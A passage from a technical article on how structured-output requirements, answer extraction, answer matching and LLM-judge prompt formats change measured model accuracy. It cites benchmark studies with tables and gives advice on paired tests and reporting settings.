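| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 36.3 |

With one reasoning field, no model lost more than a point. Haiku's large loss under the full schema was mostly due to length. About half of its responses hit the token limit, and quadrupling the limit reduced the loss to 4.7 points. GPT-4o-mini didn't hit the limit, and raising it improved the score by almost nothing. When Fan asked GPT-4o-mini for the same detailed analysis in prose, it scored 53.7%, compared with 34.3% in JSON, so the long instructions alone don't explain its loss.

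GPT-4o scored 17.0% with the answer-only schema, which shows the danger of leaving no room for working. The other models did much better, perhaps because Fan requested the format without enforcing it, so they could still write their working outside the object. An interface can remove that option by forcing a function call. When Fan did this with GPT-4o-mini, the model wrote no reasoning first and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

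The order of the fields matters for the same reason. A model writes from left to right, so if `answer` comes before `reason`, the reasoning can only justify the answer, not affect it. A JSON object has no official field order, so a validator accepts both, but many constrained decoders write the fields in the order of the schema. The evidence that order matters is indirect, since it comes from adding and removing reasoning fields, not from swapping their order. Still, putting the reasoning first has no drawback. The revised invoice schema in the previous section asks for each value before its quote. The reverse order would be better, because the model would then copy "total due 64.50" before writing the number.

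Formatting the answer after the reasoning is finished removes the conflict more completely. Fan told models to reason in prose and then write the full JSON object. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, against 54.3% when it did both at once and 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, using a second call to format the answer raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and losses in 2. Thinking mode gave a larger average gain (9.2 points), but significant losses in 11 comparisons. Longer format instructions and worked examples in the prompt left most of the accuracy loss in place.

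Thinking mode did not help with writing. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX, its quality score fell from 51.5 to 37.8. Adding the LaTeX in a second call raised it to 45.4. The losses were about as large when the judge saw the text without its markup, so the prose itself was worse.

Fan concludes that how much accuracy a model loses to the format depends on its spare capacity, and that even the strongest models lose some on hard enough problems. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON on 133 competition problems. It solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON. If the format made no difference, each of those 13 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur 9.2% of the time (exact McNemar's test). The evidence that the format doesn't affect Sonnet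 is also weaker than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other results barely changed. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service. If so, the amount of accuracy a hosted model loses to the format can change without warning.

### Small models and the calendar task

In Ray's main experiment, which used three models with under 2 billion parameters, enforcing the format raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of responses that were both valid and correct by 1 percentage point. The share containing the right answer, valid or not, fell more, from 19.7% to 11.0%, because without enforcement many right answers were in objects that a program could not use. Enforcement therefore lowers accuracy by 8.7 points for a pipeline that can repair such objects, compared with 1 point for a pipeline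 that cannot.

The enforced schema had a field for the answer but none for working. Right answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3% on two-step arithmetic, but only from 36.8% to 33.3% on true-or-false logic, which needs less working. In a smaller study of four models, Ray compared several interfaces. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct was 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with a field for a rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer.

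Of the three models, only SmolLM2-1.7B gained accuracy from enforcement. The averages imply a rise of about 6 points, from roughly 13% to 19%, while Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 11.9 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20.0. SmolLM2-1.7B had been poor at writing JSON unaided, and enforcement raised its rate of valid output by 53.2 points, but it also raised silent failures by 37.4 points. By the break-even rule from the first section, this trade is worthwhile only if a silent failure is less than 1.4 times as bad as a detectable one.

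The loss was much larger in Ray's calendar task, where Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, and two of them also had the wrong topic.

That pattern is a reason not to generalise, because a general loss of ability would probably have damaged dates, names and times as well. The test also covered only one model, one tool and one style of request.

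In addition, masking alone cannot have caused the loss if the prompt and sampling settings stayed the same. All 200 outputs were valid without enforcement, so a mask that blocked only invalid outputs would have had almost nothing to block. Something else must have differed. The prompts may not have matched, or the decoder may have been stricter than the validator, for example about spacing or field order. The main experiment has the same problem. On an object-tracking task, 98.7% of responses were valid without enforcement, yet correct answers fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with it. These figures show what can happen when a developer switches enforcement on in a real system, but they are poor evidence that masking itself damages reasoning.

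Ray also tested a version of the calendar task with delayed packaging, which scored 91.5%. That version only rewrote the answers from the run without enforcement, so its score had to match that run's.

### A notation the model finds easier

A developer can also have the model write a different format from the one the software reads, because a program can convert one notation into another without loss. Ahmed and colleagues trained two small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured data in six notations that encoded the same information. For "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", the plain-word version was `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`. The results below are for the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 1,357 orders written by people.

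| Share of orders (%) | Correct | Silent failure | Unparseable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Same layout with symbols | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Nested brackets (the dataset's own format) | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| JSON | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

The silent failure rate was 10.4 percentage points lower with plain words than with JSON. More correct orders accounted for 5.9 points of that difference. The other 4.5 points were failures that became visible, nearly all because the output did not parse. JSON almost always parsed, so nearly every mistake in it was silent. Even if constrained decoding turned every unparseable plain-word order into a silent failure, the silent failure rate for plain words would be 9.1%, still well below JSON's.

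Much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes in negation. When using plain words, the model writes "no onions" as a customer would, whereas the other notations need a symbol or special construct. Mistakes in negation caused silent failures in about 5% of orders with JSON, but only 0.2% with plain words.

Length does not explain why plain words did better. The version with symbols was about as long as the plain-word version, but the share of orders it got right was 7.8 points lower. On the second model, LFM2.5-350M, plain words took slightly more tokens than symbols but still had a lower silent failure rate, at 10.0% compared with 13.1% for symbols and 19.1% for JSON.

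Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, and Ahmed and colleagues trained them on each notation with a single dataset. A large model trained on a lot of JSON may gain nothing from plain words, especially if it learns the notation only from a prompt. The result still shows that a low parse-error rate is a poor reason to choose a format.

### Choosing a method with a paired test

The loss in answer quality from requiring a format varies so much with the model, task, schema and software that developers need to measure it on their own system. A paired test gives every method the same inputs, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

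1. Collect a few hundred real inputs with known answers, including some for which the right response is "not stated".
2. Run each input in four ways: free text, the format requested, the same prompt with enforcement, and free reasoning followed by packaging. Put any reasoning field before the answer.
3. Keep the model version and thinking mode the same, and set the token limit high enough that no response is cut off.
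4. Label every output as correct, silent failure, unparseable or refused. For unparseable outputs, also note whether the text contains the right answer.
5. For each pair of methods, count the inputs that only the first got right and those that only the second got right, and apply McNemar's test. Do the same for silent failures.

Suppose that, out of 400 invoices, 22 are right only with enforcement and 9 are right only without it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance alone about 3% of the time, so the gain of 13 correct invoices is probably real. If silent failures also rise by 13, detectable failures must fall by 26. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if a silent failure is less than twice as bad as a detectable one.

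The comparisons also suggest what to change. If accuracy drops as soon as the prompt asks for the format, the schema may leave too little room for reasoning, and the simplest fix is to add a reasoning field. If accuracy drops only when the format is enforced, the next step is to read the unparseable outputs that contained right answers. If these outputs contain reasoning in prose followed by an object, it makes sense to apply the constraint only when the model puts its answer into the format. If nearly all outputs were valid before enforcement and accuracy still drops, the likely cause is a mismatch between the prompt, the decoder and the validator.

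Packaging a free-text answer into an object can introduce errors, so a program should check that the value in the object also appears in the answer. Packaging also takes a second call, which roughly doubles the number of tokens. Enforcing the format adds less overhead. In Luv Verma's tests, it slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

The test needs repeating after any change to the model, the schema or the software that runs them. SmolLM2's accuracy differed when Ray ran it with the same schema on two popular serving programs.

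## Extracting the answer and matching it to the key

Even with a fixed response format, the same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how long the evaluator lets a response be, which part they extract as the answer, and what they count as a match with the key. Mistakes in these choices mostly produce false fails, but some produce false passes.

### Responses that stop before the answer

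Luv Verma varied only the token limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. The model writes out its working before the answer.

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Eight tokens cover only the first few words of the working, so the extractor has no final number to find. The score of 0.08% is one correct answer out of 1,319 problems.

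A response that is cut off can still contain an answer. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% were right, so at least 10.7% of the problems got a right answer from a response that was cut off, presumably because the model had stated its answer and carried on writing. A high cut-off rate is a reason to raise the limit and run the test again, but it does not measure how many answers were lost.

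On 512 of the problems, raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 answers and made none worse. On the full set, raising it again to 4,096 changed seven answers but improved none. This second increase raised the average response length only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses end well before the limit.

Thinking mode needs a higher token limit. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning, never reached an answer field, and scored 8.4%. Someone comparing that score with the 51.55% above might wrongly conclude that thinking makes the model worse at arithmetic.

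### Three extractors on identical text

In another test, Luv Verma generated one set of responses to the same problems and scored it with three extractors.

| Extractor | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

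The marker rule missed responses that gave their final value somewhere else. The third rule often returned an intermediate result, such as the 12 in "3 × 4 = 12", because equals signs also appear in the working.

The last-number rule did best on this set, but in the first section it mistook 30 days for the invoice total. It can also cause a false pass. If the key is 18 and the model concludes "She earns 20 dollars, not 18", the rule returns 18 and the checker accepts a wrong answer.

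A live system has no key, so when an extractor takes the wrong number from a correct response, the result is a silent failure instead of a false fail.

With the same model, problems and 512-token limit, Luv Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% in the length test but 87.87% under the strict marker rule. The prompt or the definition of "strict" presumably differed. Without those details, a reader could mistake the 4.2-point gap for a difference between two models.

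### Scoring the probability of a letter

Evaluators commonly score a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. They can let the model write a response and extract the letter from it, or they can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The second method takes less compute and needs no extractor, but it works only if the model would write one of those letters next.

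Luv Verma tried both methods with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Some runs used a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

| Scoring path | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written response, chat template, no worked examples | 77.2% |
| Written response, chat template, five worked examples | 75.2% |
| Letter probabilities, plain prompt, five worked examples | 75.8% |
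| Letter probabilities at the first position, chat template | 21.1% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the last path measured almost nothing. After a chat template, a model may well begin with "The correct answer is". "The" then gets most of the probability at the first position, and the tiny amounts left for the four letters are a poor indication of which one the model would choose.

Scores from written responses and scores from letter probabilities measured with a chat template differed by 56 points for this model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Reading a few written responses before the full run would show whether they begin with the answer letter.

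The order of worked examples in the prompt can also affect the score. Luv Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The original dataset's order gave the lowest score. The effect can therefore be large, but a test of five orders on one model is too narrow to establish its usual size.

One possible reason is that models copy patterns from the examples. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked the "right" answers at random. They moved the right answer to a chosen position in both the examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95% on these meaningless questions, so they must have learned from the examples where the right answer would be.

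### Losses in parsing and losses in matching

Automatic checking can fail in parsing, when the extractor finds nothing, or in matching, when the extractor finds the answer but the comparison rejects it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured both problems for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told every model to end with "Final answer: [answer]" and extracted the answer with a regular expression, a text search pattern. They used an LLM judge's verdicts as the reference. In a check with 3,212 human labels, the judge agreed with the raters 97.5% of the time.

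| Model and type of task | Points lost in parsing | Points lost in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | 0.1 | −0.2 |

More than 60% of Llama's mathematics responses broke the format, and its loss of 29 points implies that roughly half of those contained the right answer. A better extractor would have helped Llama but barely helped Qwen, whose responses nearly always parsed. Qwen lost points when its answers were matched to the key, which moved it down almost 18 places among the 36 models on multiple choice, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose 6 places.

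A negative loss means matching raised the score, because false passes outnumbered false fails. For Llama-3 1B on multiple choice, matching added 1.7 points. These are net figures, so a loss close to zero can hide errors in both directions.

Many of the repair rules in the first section are forms of *normalisation*, which rewrites the answer and the key in one standard form before comparing them. For example, "2.00" and "2$" both become 2. Every such rule also removes a distinction that may matter in another task. Ignoring percent signs makes 5% equal to 5, and ignoring units makes 95 seconds equal to 95 minutes.

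*Equivalence checking* tests whether two answers written differently have the same value. For mathematics, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify, a program that can treat 7/5 and 1.4 as equal. For answers taken from a passage, they used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, not whether they mean the same thing. If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris, which lies on the Seine", only one of the nine words matches, so the score is 0.2 out of 1 and a cut-off of 0.5 rejects a right answer. If the key is "the Treaty of Paris", the wrong answer "the Treaty of Rome" scores 0.75 and passes.

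Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues replaced the regular expression and the matching rules with a small model trained to compare an answer with the key. The model agreed with the reference verdicts on 93.7% of responses to MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 73.3% for the regular expression. On GSM8K, where answers are plain numbers, agreement rose less, from 94.4% to 98.8%. The LLM judge that produced the reference verdicts had also labelled the small model's training data, which gave the model an advantage in this comparison.

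### Commas, points and Bengali digits

Number formats differ between languages, so an extractor written for English can create a false gap in scores between them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found this in MGSM, a set of 250 word problems in English and ten other languages. A widely used extractor for MGSM looks for a fixed answer word in each language, deletes all commas in the text that follows, takes the last number, and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. The table shows the results of running that code on some typical answers.

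| Text in the response | Intended value | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English) | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 (French) | 2000 | 2 |
| 2 000 (French) | 2000 | 000 |
| 18,00 (French) | 18 | 1800 |

A rule can't determine from the characters alone whether 2.000 means two or two thousand. It also needs the language or knowledge of which answers are plausible.

A new extractor raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, while its English score stayed at 97.6%. Peter and colleagues then corrected faulty questions, many of them mistranslated, which raised the French score to 98.4% and the English score to 99.6%. The gap between the two languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, and the new extractor accounted for more than half of the reduction. Gemma3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali digits. The new extractor converts those digits, and it raised the model's Bengali score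 from 45.2% to 86.4%.

The old extractor did not lower every model's score. DeepSeek V3 scored 91.2% in French with either extractor, probably because it wrote numbers in the English format. The old extractor in effect penalised models for using the number format a French reader would expect.

The new extractor drops two zeros after a comma or a point because every MGSM answer is a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn that other tasks will need different rules. An unstated unit can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In one MGSM problem, 60 potatoes each take a minute and a half to peel and 5 seconds to cut, and the question doesn't specify a unit for the total time. Both 95 minutes and 5,700 seconds are right, but a checker that compares only the numbers accepts just the one in the key.

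It is safer to prevent the ambiguity by naming the unit in the question and asking for digits with no thousands separator. A numeric JSON field also helps, although enforcement can turn "64,50" into 64, as in the masking example in the previous section.

### Lists matched by position

If a question needs several answers, the scorer usually compares the response with the key line by line. A model that adds the heading "Translations:" shifts every answer down one line, so a list of right answers can score zero.

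Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues met this problem in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), when they tested 15 models on new puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They scored the responses before and after cleaning up the format. The score combines exact matches with a measure of how many character sequences the model's answer shares with the key.

| Model | Before | After |
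|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The clean-up moved Gemini ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol, which mattered because the two proprietary models with the best automatic scores went on to the contest's official jury. The jury gave Claude 79.5 points and Gemini 60.5, which is closer to the scores after the clean-up than to those before it. This is only rough support for the clean-up, since the jury also marked the models' explanations.

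A simple measure of format compliance would not have predicted these changes. Before the clean-up, Claude and GPT 5.6 Sol both had the right line format on 13 of 14 tasks (92.9%). Fixing one task can raise the average by at most about 8 points, but Claude's exact-match score rose by 15.3. Some of its answers must have had faults that the line-format measure missed, such as item labels in front of the words.

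The clean-up also repaired JSON lists written on a single line. The prompt had allowed JSON lists, so rejecting these would have been an error in the scorer. The clean-up could not repair empty answers.

### A gap that better extraction did not explain

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows, with its Korean results, that the extractor is not always to blame for a surprising gap between languages. The study compared 15 open-weight models using BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks, and found that the models ranked differently in Korean and English. The prompts required models to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command. For Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 97.99% of Korean responses but only 13.33% of English ones.

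Better rules for extracting answers from Korean phrases such as "the answer is B" cut Gemma's extraction failures to 1.14% and those of another model, Olmo-3-7B, from 66.77% to 14.81%. Even so, rescoring hardly changed the rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders. The researchers also read 160 responses where the new rules still extracted nothing, and only 2 contained a valid answer. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered.

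This is good evidence that extraction did not cause most of the differences in ranking, but it does not show that Gemma's first Korean score was right. With 15 models, the correlation is still 0.99 if one model moves up two places, and most of the small changes came from Gemma. The size of the repair is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the share of Gemma's Korean responses with no extracted answer as 43.40%, not 1.14%. That table may come from an earlier version of the rules.

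### Fallback rules and guessed letters

A fallback rule determines what happens when the main extractor finds nothing. The Korean rules are useful because they look for an answer that the model wrote. Other fallbacks supply an answer whether or not the model gave one. Nowak and colleagues describe choosing an option at random as the standard fallback in multiple-choice tests.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses to four-option questions contain no answer, and the grading script assigns each of them a random letter. About 25 of those letters will match the key, which adds about 2.5 percentage points to the score. A model that returned only empty responses would score about 25%. The other 75 letters look like ordinary wrong answers, so the results file doesn't show that any answers were missing.

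Nowak and colleagues' own method puts a dash instead of a letter in front of every option, asks the model to write out its choice in full, and selects the option closest in meaning to what the model wrote. This reduced the variance caused by moving the right answer around to about a third. If the extractor finds no final answer, the method uses the last sentence of the response. They found that this rarely happened, but it means that every response is matched to an option. If a response is cut off while the model is explaining why an option is wrong, the method may select that option. A minimum similarity score would let it return "no answer" instead.

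Whatever the fallback, the scorer should record which rule produced each answer, so the evaluator can count how often the fallback ran and check its accuracy separately.

### When 81% and 90% are both correct

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. The extractor finds an answer in 900 responses, and 810 of those answers are right. The score depends on how the other 100 responses are counted.

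| Treatment of the 100 unparsed responses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 810 / 1,000 | 81.0% |
| Leave them out | 810 / 900 | 90.0% |
| Replace each with a random letter | (810 + 25) / 1,000 | 83.5% |
| Read them and find 40 right answers | (810 + 40) / 1,000 | 85.0% |

For someone who wants to use the model, the first two scores measure different things. The system delivers a usable right answer 81% of the time, and 90% of the answers it accepts are right. In the terms of the first section, 81% of outputs are correct, 9% are silent failures and 10% are detectable failures.

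Neither score is enough to show how many questions the model can answer. The true figure lies between 81%, if none of the unparsed responses contains a right answer, and 91%, if all of them do. Excluding unparsed responses assumes that they are right as often as the rest. That assumption was wrong in both of the cases above where it can be checked. About half of Llama-3 70B's badly formatted mathematics responses contained the right answer, while almost none of the leftover Korean responses did.

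The choice can also change which model scores higher. A second model whose 1,000 responses all parse, with 850 correct, beats the first by 85% to 81% if unparsed responses count as wrong, but loses by 85% to 90% if they are excluded. Excluding them also means that the two models are scored on different questions. If a model hits the token limit mainly on long, difficult problems, failing to finish them can raise its score.

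### Should a format error count as a wrong answer?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language being tested. Another argument for this is that a program that needs a boxed letter cannot use an essay, even an accurate one.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important skill, but argue that it should not distort a measurement of knowledge, mathematics or reading.

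Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) show in *Script Fragmentation and Format* that the distortion can be serious. They gave ten open-weight models the same questions in English and Bengali, then marked the responses in two ways. One method accepted only responses that began with the expected answer, and the other used an LLM judge that marked responses regardless of format. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1 70B, which tends to write its reasoning before its answer.

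| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that did not begin with a valid answer | 49.4% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy by exact match | 45.8% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy by LLM judge | 93.5% | 87.9% |

The model is much better in Bengali when scored by exact match, but somewhat better in English when scored by the judge. Format errors were more than twice as common in one language as in the other, so they did not cancel out. For models with format-error rates below 5% in both languages, the two methods' estimates of the language gap were within 5 points of each other.

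The judge also made mistakes. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a text continues, it scored seven models at 35% to 42% in English, while exact match scored them at 58% to 91%. Most of those models had made almost no format errors, so the judge was probably rejecting correct short answers. Bhowmik and colleagues recommend publishing the format-error rate next to the accuracy, which doesn't require trusting the judge.

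Much of what is called format error is not in dispute. A response with no answer is wrong on either view. A response cut off by the evaluator's own limit should be rerun, unless the real system will have the same limit. If the response followed the prompt but the scorer could not parse it, the scorer needs fixing. The disagreement is over correct answers in a format that the prompt did not allow. These should count as wrong if the score is meant to predict how a system with the same parser will perform, and as right if it is meant to measure mathematical ability or knowledge of Korean. A benchmark can serve both purposes by publishing both scores.

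### Settings that a report must state

A published score should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the software that ran the model. Luv Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two implementations of the same attention calculation, a central step in the model, and the response text changed on 55.1% of 256 word problems. Accuracy was 90.2% with one implementation and 92.6% with the other. Repeated runs with the same implementation changed less than 1% of the responses. A 2.4-point difference on 256 problems could be chance, but readers can't investigate it if the report omits the software.

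The entries below are for the invented test of 1,000 questions. If a record has several fields, the extraction and matching rules have to be stated for each one.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and numerical precision; thinking mode off |
| Software | Serving program, version and attention implementation; no random sampling |
| Questions | All 1,000, with the version of the answer key |
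| Prompt | Full text and chat template; five worked examples in the order printed |
| Scoring path | Written response (for letter probabilities, also the position scored) |
| Length | Limit of 2,048 tokens; median 310 used; 4 responses cut off |
| Extractor | Letter after the last "Answer:"; code published |
| Normalisation | Capitals, brackets and full stops ignored |
| Matching | Same letter as the key, or the full text of the right option |
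| Fallback | None; a missing answer stays missing |
| Counts | 1,000 questions, 900 parsed, 810 right |
| Unparsed responses | Counted as wrong, giving 81.0%; accuracy on parsed responses 90.0% |
| Check by hand | All 100 unparsed responses read, 40 with a right answer; 100 parsed responses read, 1 extracted wrongly |

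## How formatting changes an LLM judge's scores

When an LLM judge checks answers without an answer key, the format of both the answer and the verdict can affect the result. The judge may favour one layout of an answer over another, and its verdict may depend on whether it has to give a rating, a label or a choice between two answers. Neither effect shows up as an error, because every verdict still parses.

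### The same answer in two layouts

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the first effect with 50 pairs of answers on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. In each pair, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Five judges compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The bias score is the share of comparisons that markdown won minus the share that prose won. Two people also chose between the versions for 30 of the pairs.

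| Judge | Bias score | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Chose prose (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% |

Order mattered far less. When the two answers were identical, no judge's bias towards one position exceeded 0.04.

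The 73% understates Llama's preference for markdown, because Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs. When it picked a side, it chose markdown 22 times out of 23. GPT-4o chose markdown 16 times and prose 12 times, so it chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the human rate.

The human check is small, and Soumik was one of the two people in it. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the true human rate could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's 73% but well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models. The LLM judges are from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one would need its own test.

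Bias scores from different studies are hard to compare. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures style bias by putting a single bullet in front of a factual answer, and notes that the result depends on how long the text after the bullet is.

### Is a preference for markdown a mistake?

The judges may prefer markdown partly because it makes some answers easier to read. Claude chose markdown in every comparison on mathematics but had no net preference in creative writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was +1.00 in mathematics but only +0.25 in creative writing. A list makes the steps of a calculation easier to follow but does little for a story. Soumik doesn't break down the human choices by topic, so the overall 57% is compatible with a strong human preference for markdown in mathematics.

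*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting swayed people as well as LLM judges. Even a strong human preference for richly formatted answers would not show that they are more readable, since a reader may like an answer because it looks thorough. A better test of readability would measure whether people find the information faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

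Whether formatting helps also depends on where the answer will appear. Headings help on a screen that renders them, but they are useless in a voice assistant. If layout matters to the user, it should have its own criterion in the rubric, so that a developer can see how much it contributes to the score.

The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so the test shows that layout can sway a judge between equivalent answers. It doesn't show that layout can make a wrong answer beat a right one. Telling the judge to reason step by step reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. Soumik also recommends standardising the layout or telling the judge to ignore it, but neither was among the nine remedies in the study.

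### Ratings, labels and ties

The form of the verdict limits how finely a judge can distinguish between answers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in several formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so a program that keeps the best answer would usually have to pick at random among the tied answers. With a 0–100 scale, this happened on 40–47% of prompts. The judges gave mostly multiples of five, which made the scale coarser. It distinguished answers about as well as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels.

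The choice of scale can also shift the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent reasoning models on rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 tended to rate toxicity too high, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. These are the larger effects, and across all designs the average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points.

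When given the correct answers to hard questions, the same judges were 96.5% accurate at marking responses as correct or incorrect. More detailed instructions barely changed their accuracy, but the share of their errors that were false passes fell by 28.9 percentage points. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore let through very different numbers of silent failures.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports a large effect from asking a judge for a verdict without reasoning. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. When it had to return only a label, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the outcome changed on 41.6% of prompts. Some of those outcomes would have changed anyway, since rerunning the original judge prompt altered 21.2% of outcomes and rerunning the label-only version altered 5.6%. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves 28.2 percentage points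 due to the change of judge prompt. The label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

The label-only judge was more repeatable, but that doesn't make it more accurate. A judge that always said "tie" would be perfectly repeatable.

### One judgement, two output stages

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to find why a judge's verdict changes with the response format. Gemma-3-12B, one of the five, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

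The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that deserved opposite verdicts and traced which internal connections carried the difference to the output. They did this once for a 1–5 rating and once for a label such as Yes/No or True/False. Both formats used a common set of components in the middle and later layers, but the paths separated nearer the output. In Gemma-3-12B, they analysed 17 attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Three served both formats, nine served only the rating and five served only the label.

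They then tested whether the common components hold the judgement. They recorded the activity of those components while the model gave a rating of 5, then inserted it into a run that would normally end in "No". If the label stage only reports a judgement made earlier, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. In the other four models, the insertion changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 tests.

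Feldhus and colleagues blame the failures on fragile output stages, especially when the judge must choose among three labels, but acknowledge an alternative explanation that the shared activity may itself depend on the format. The case for a single judgement with two output stages is therefore strong for one small model and weaker for the others, and nobody has shown that it holds for large commercial judges. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that a rating of 4 or 5 means "pass". It is safer to collect both kinds of verdict on the same answers and see where they disagree.

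### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Small edits to the scoring prompt also change scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a prompt that described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and gave no reference answer. The table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed when they altered that prompt.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
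|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A replace the numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals replace the numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Added reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

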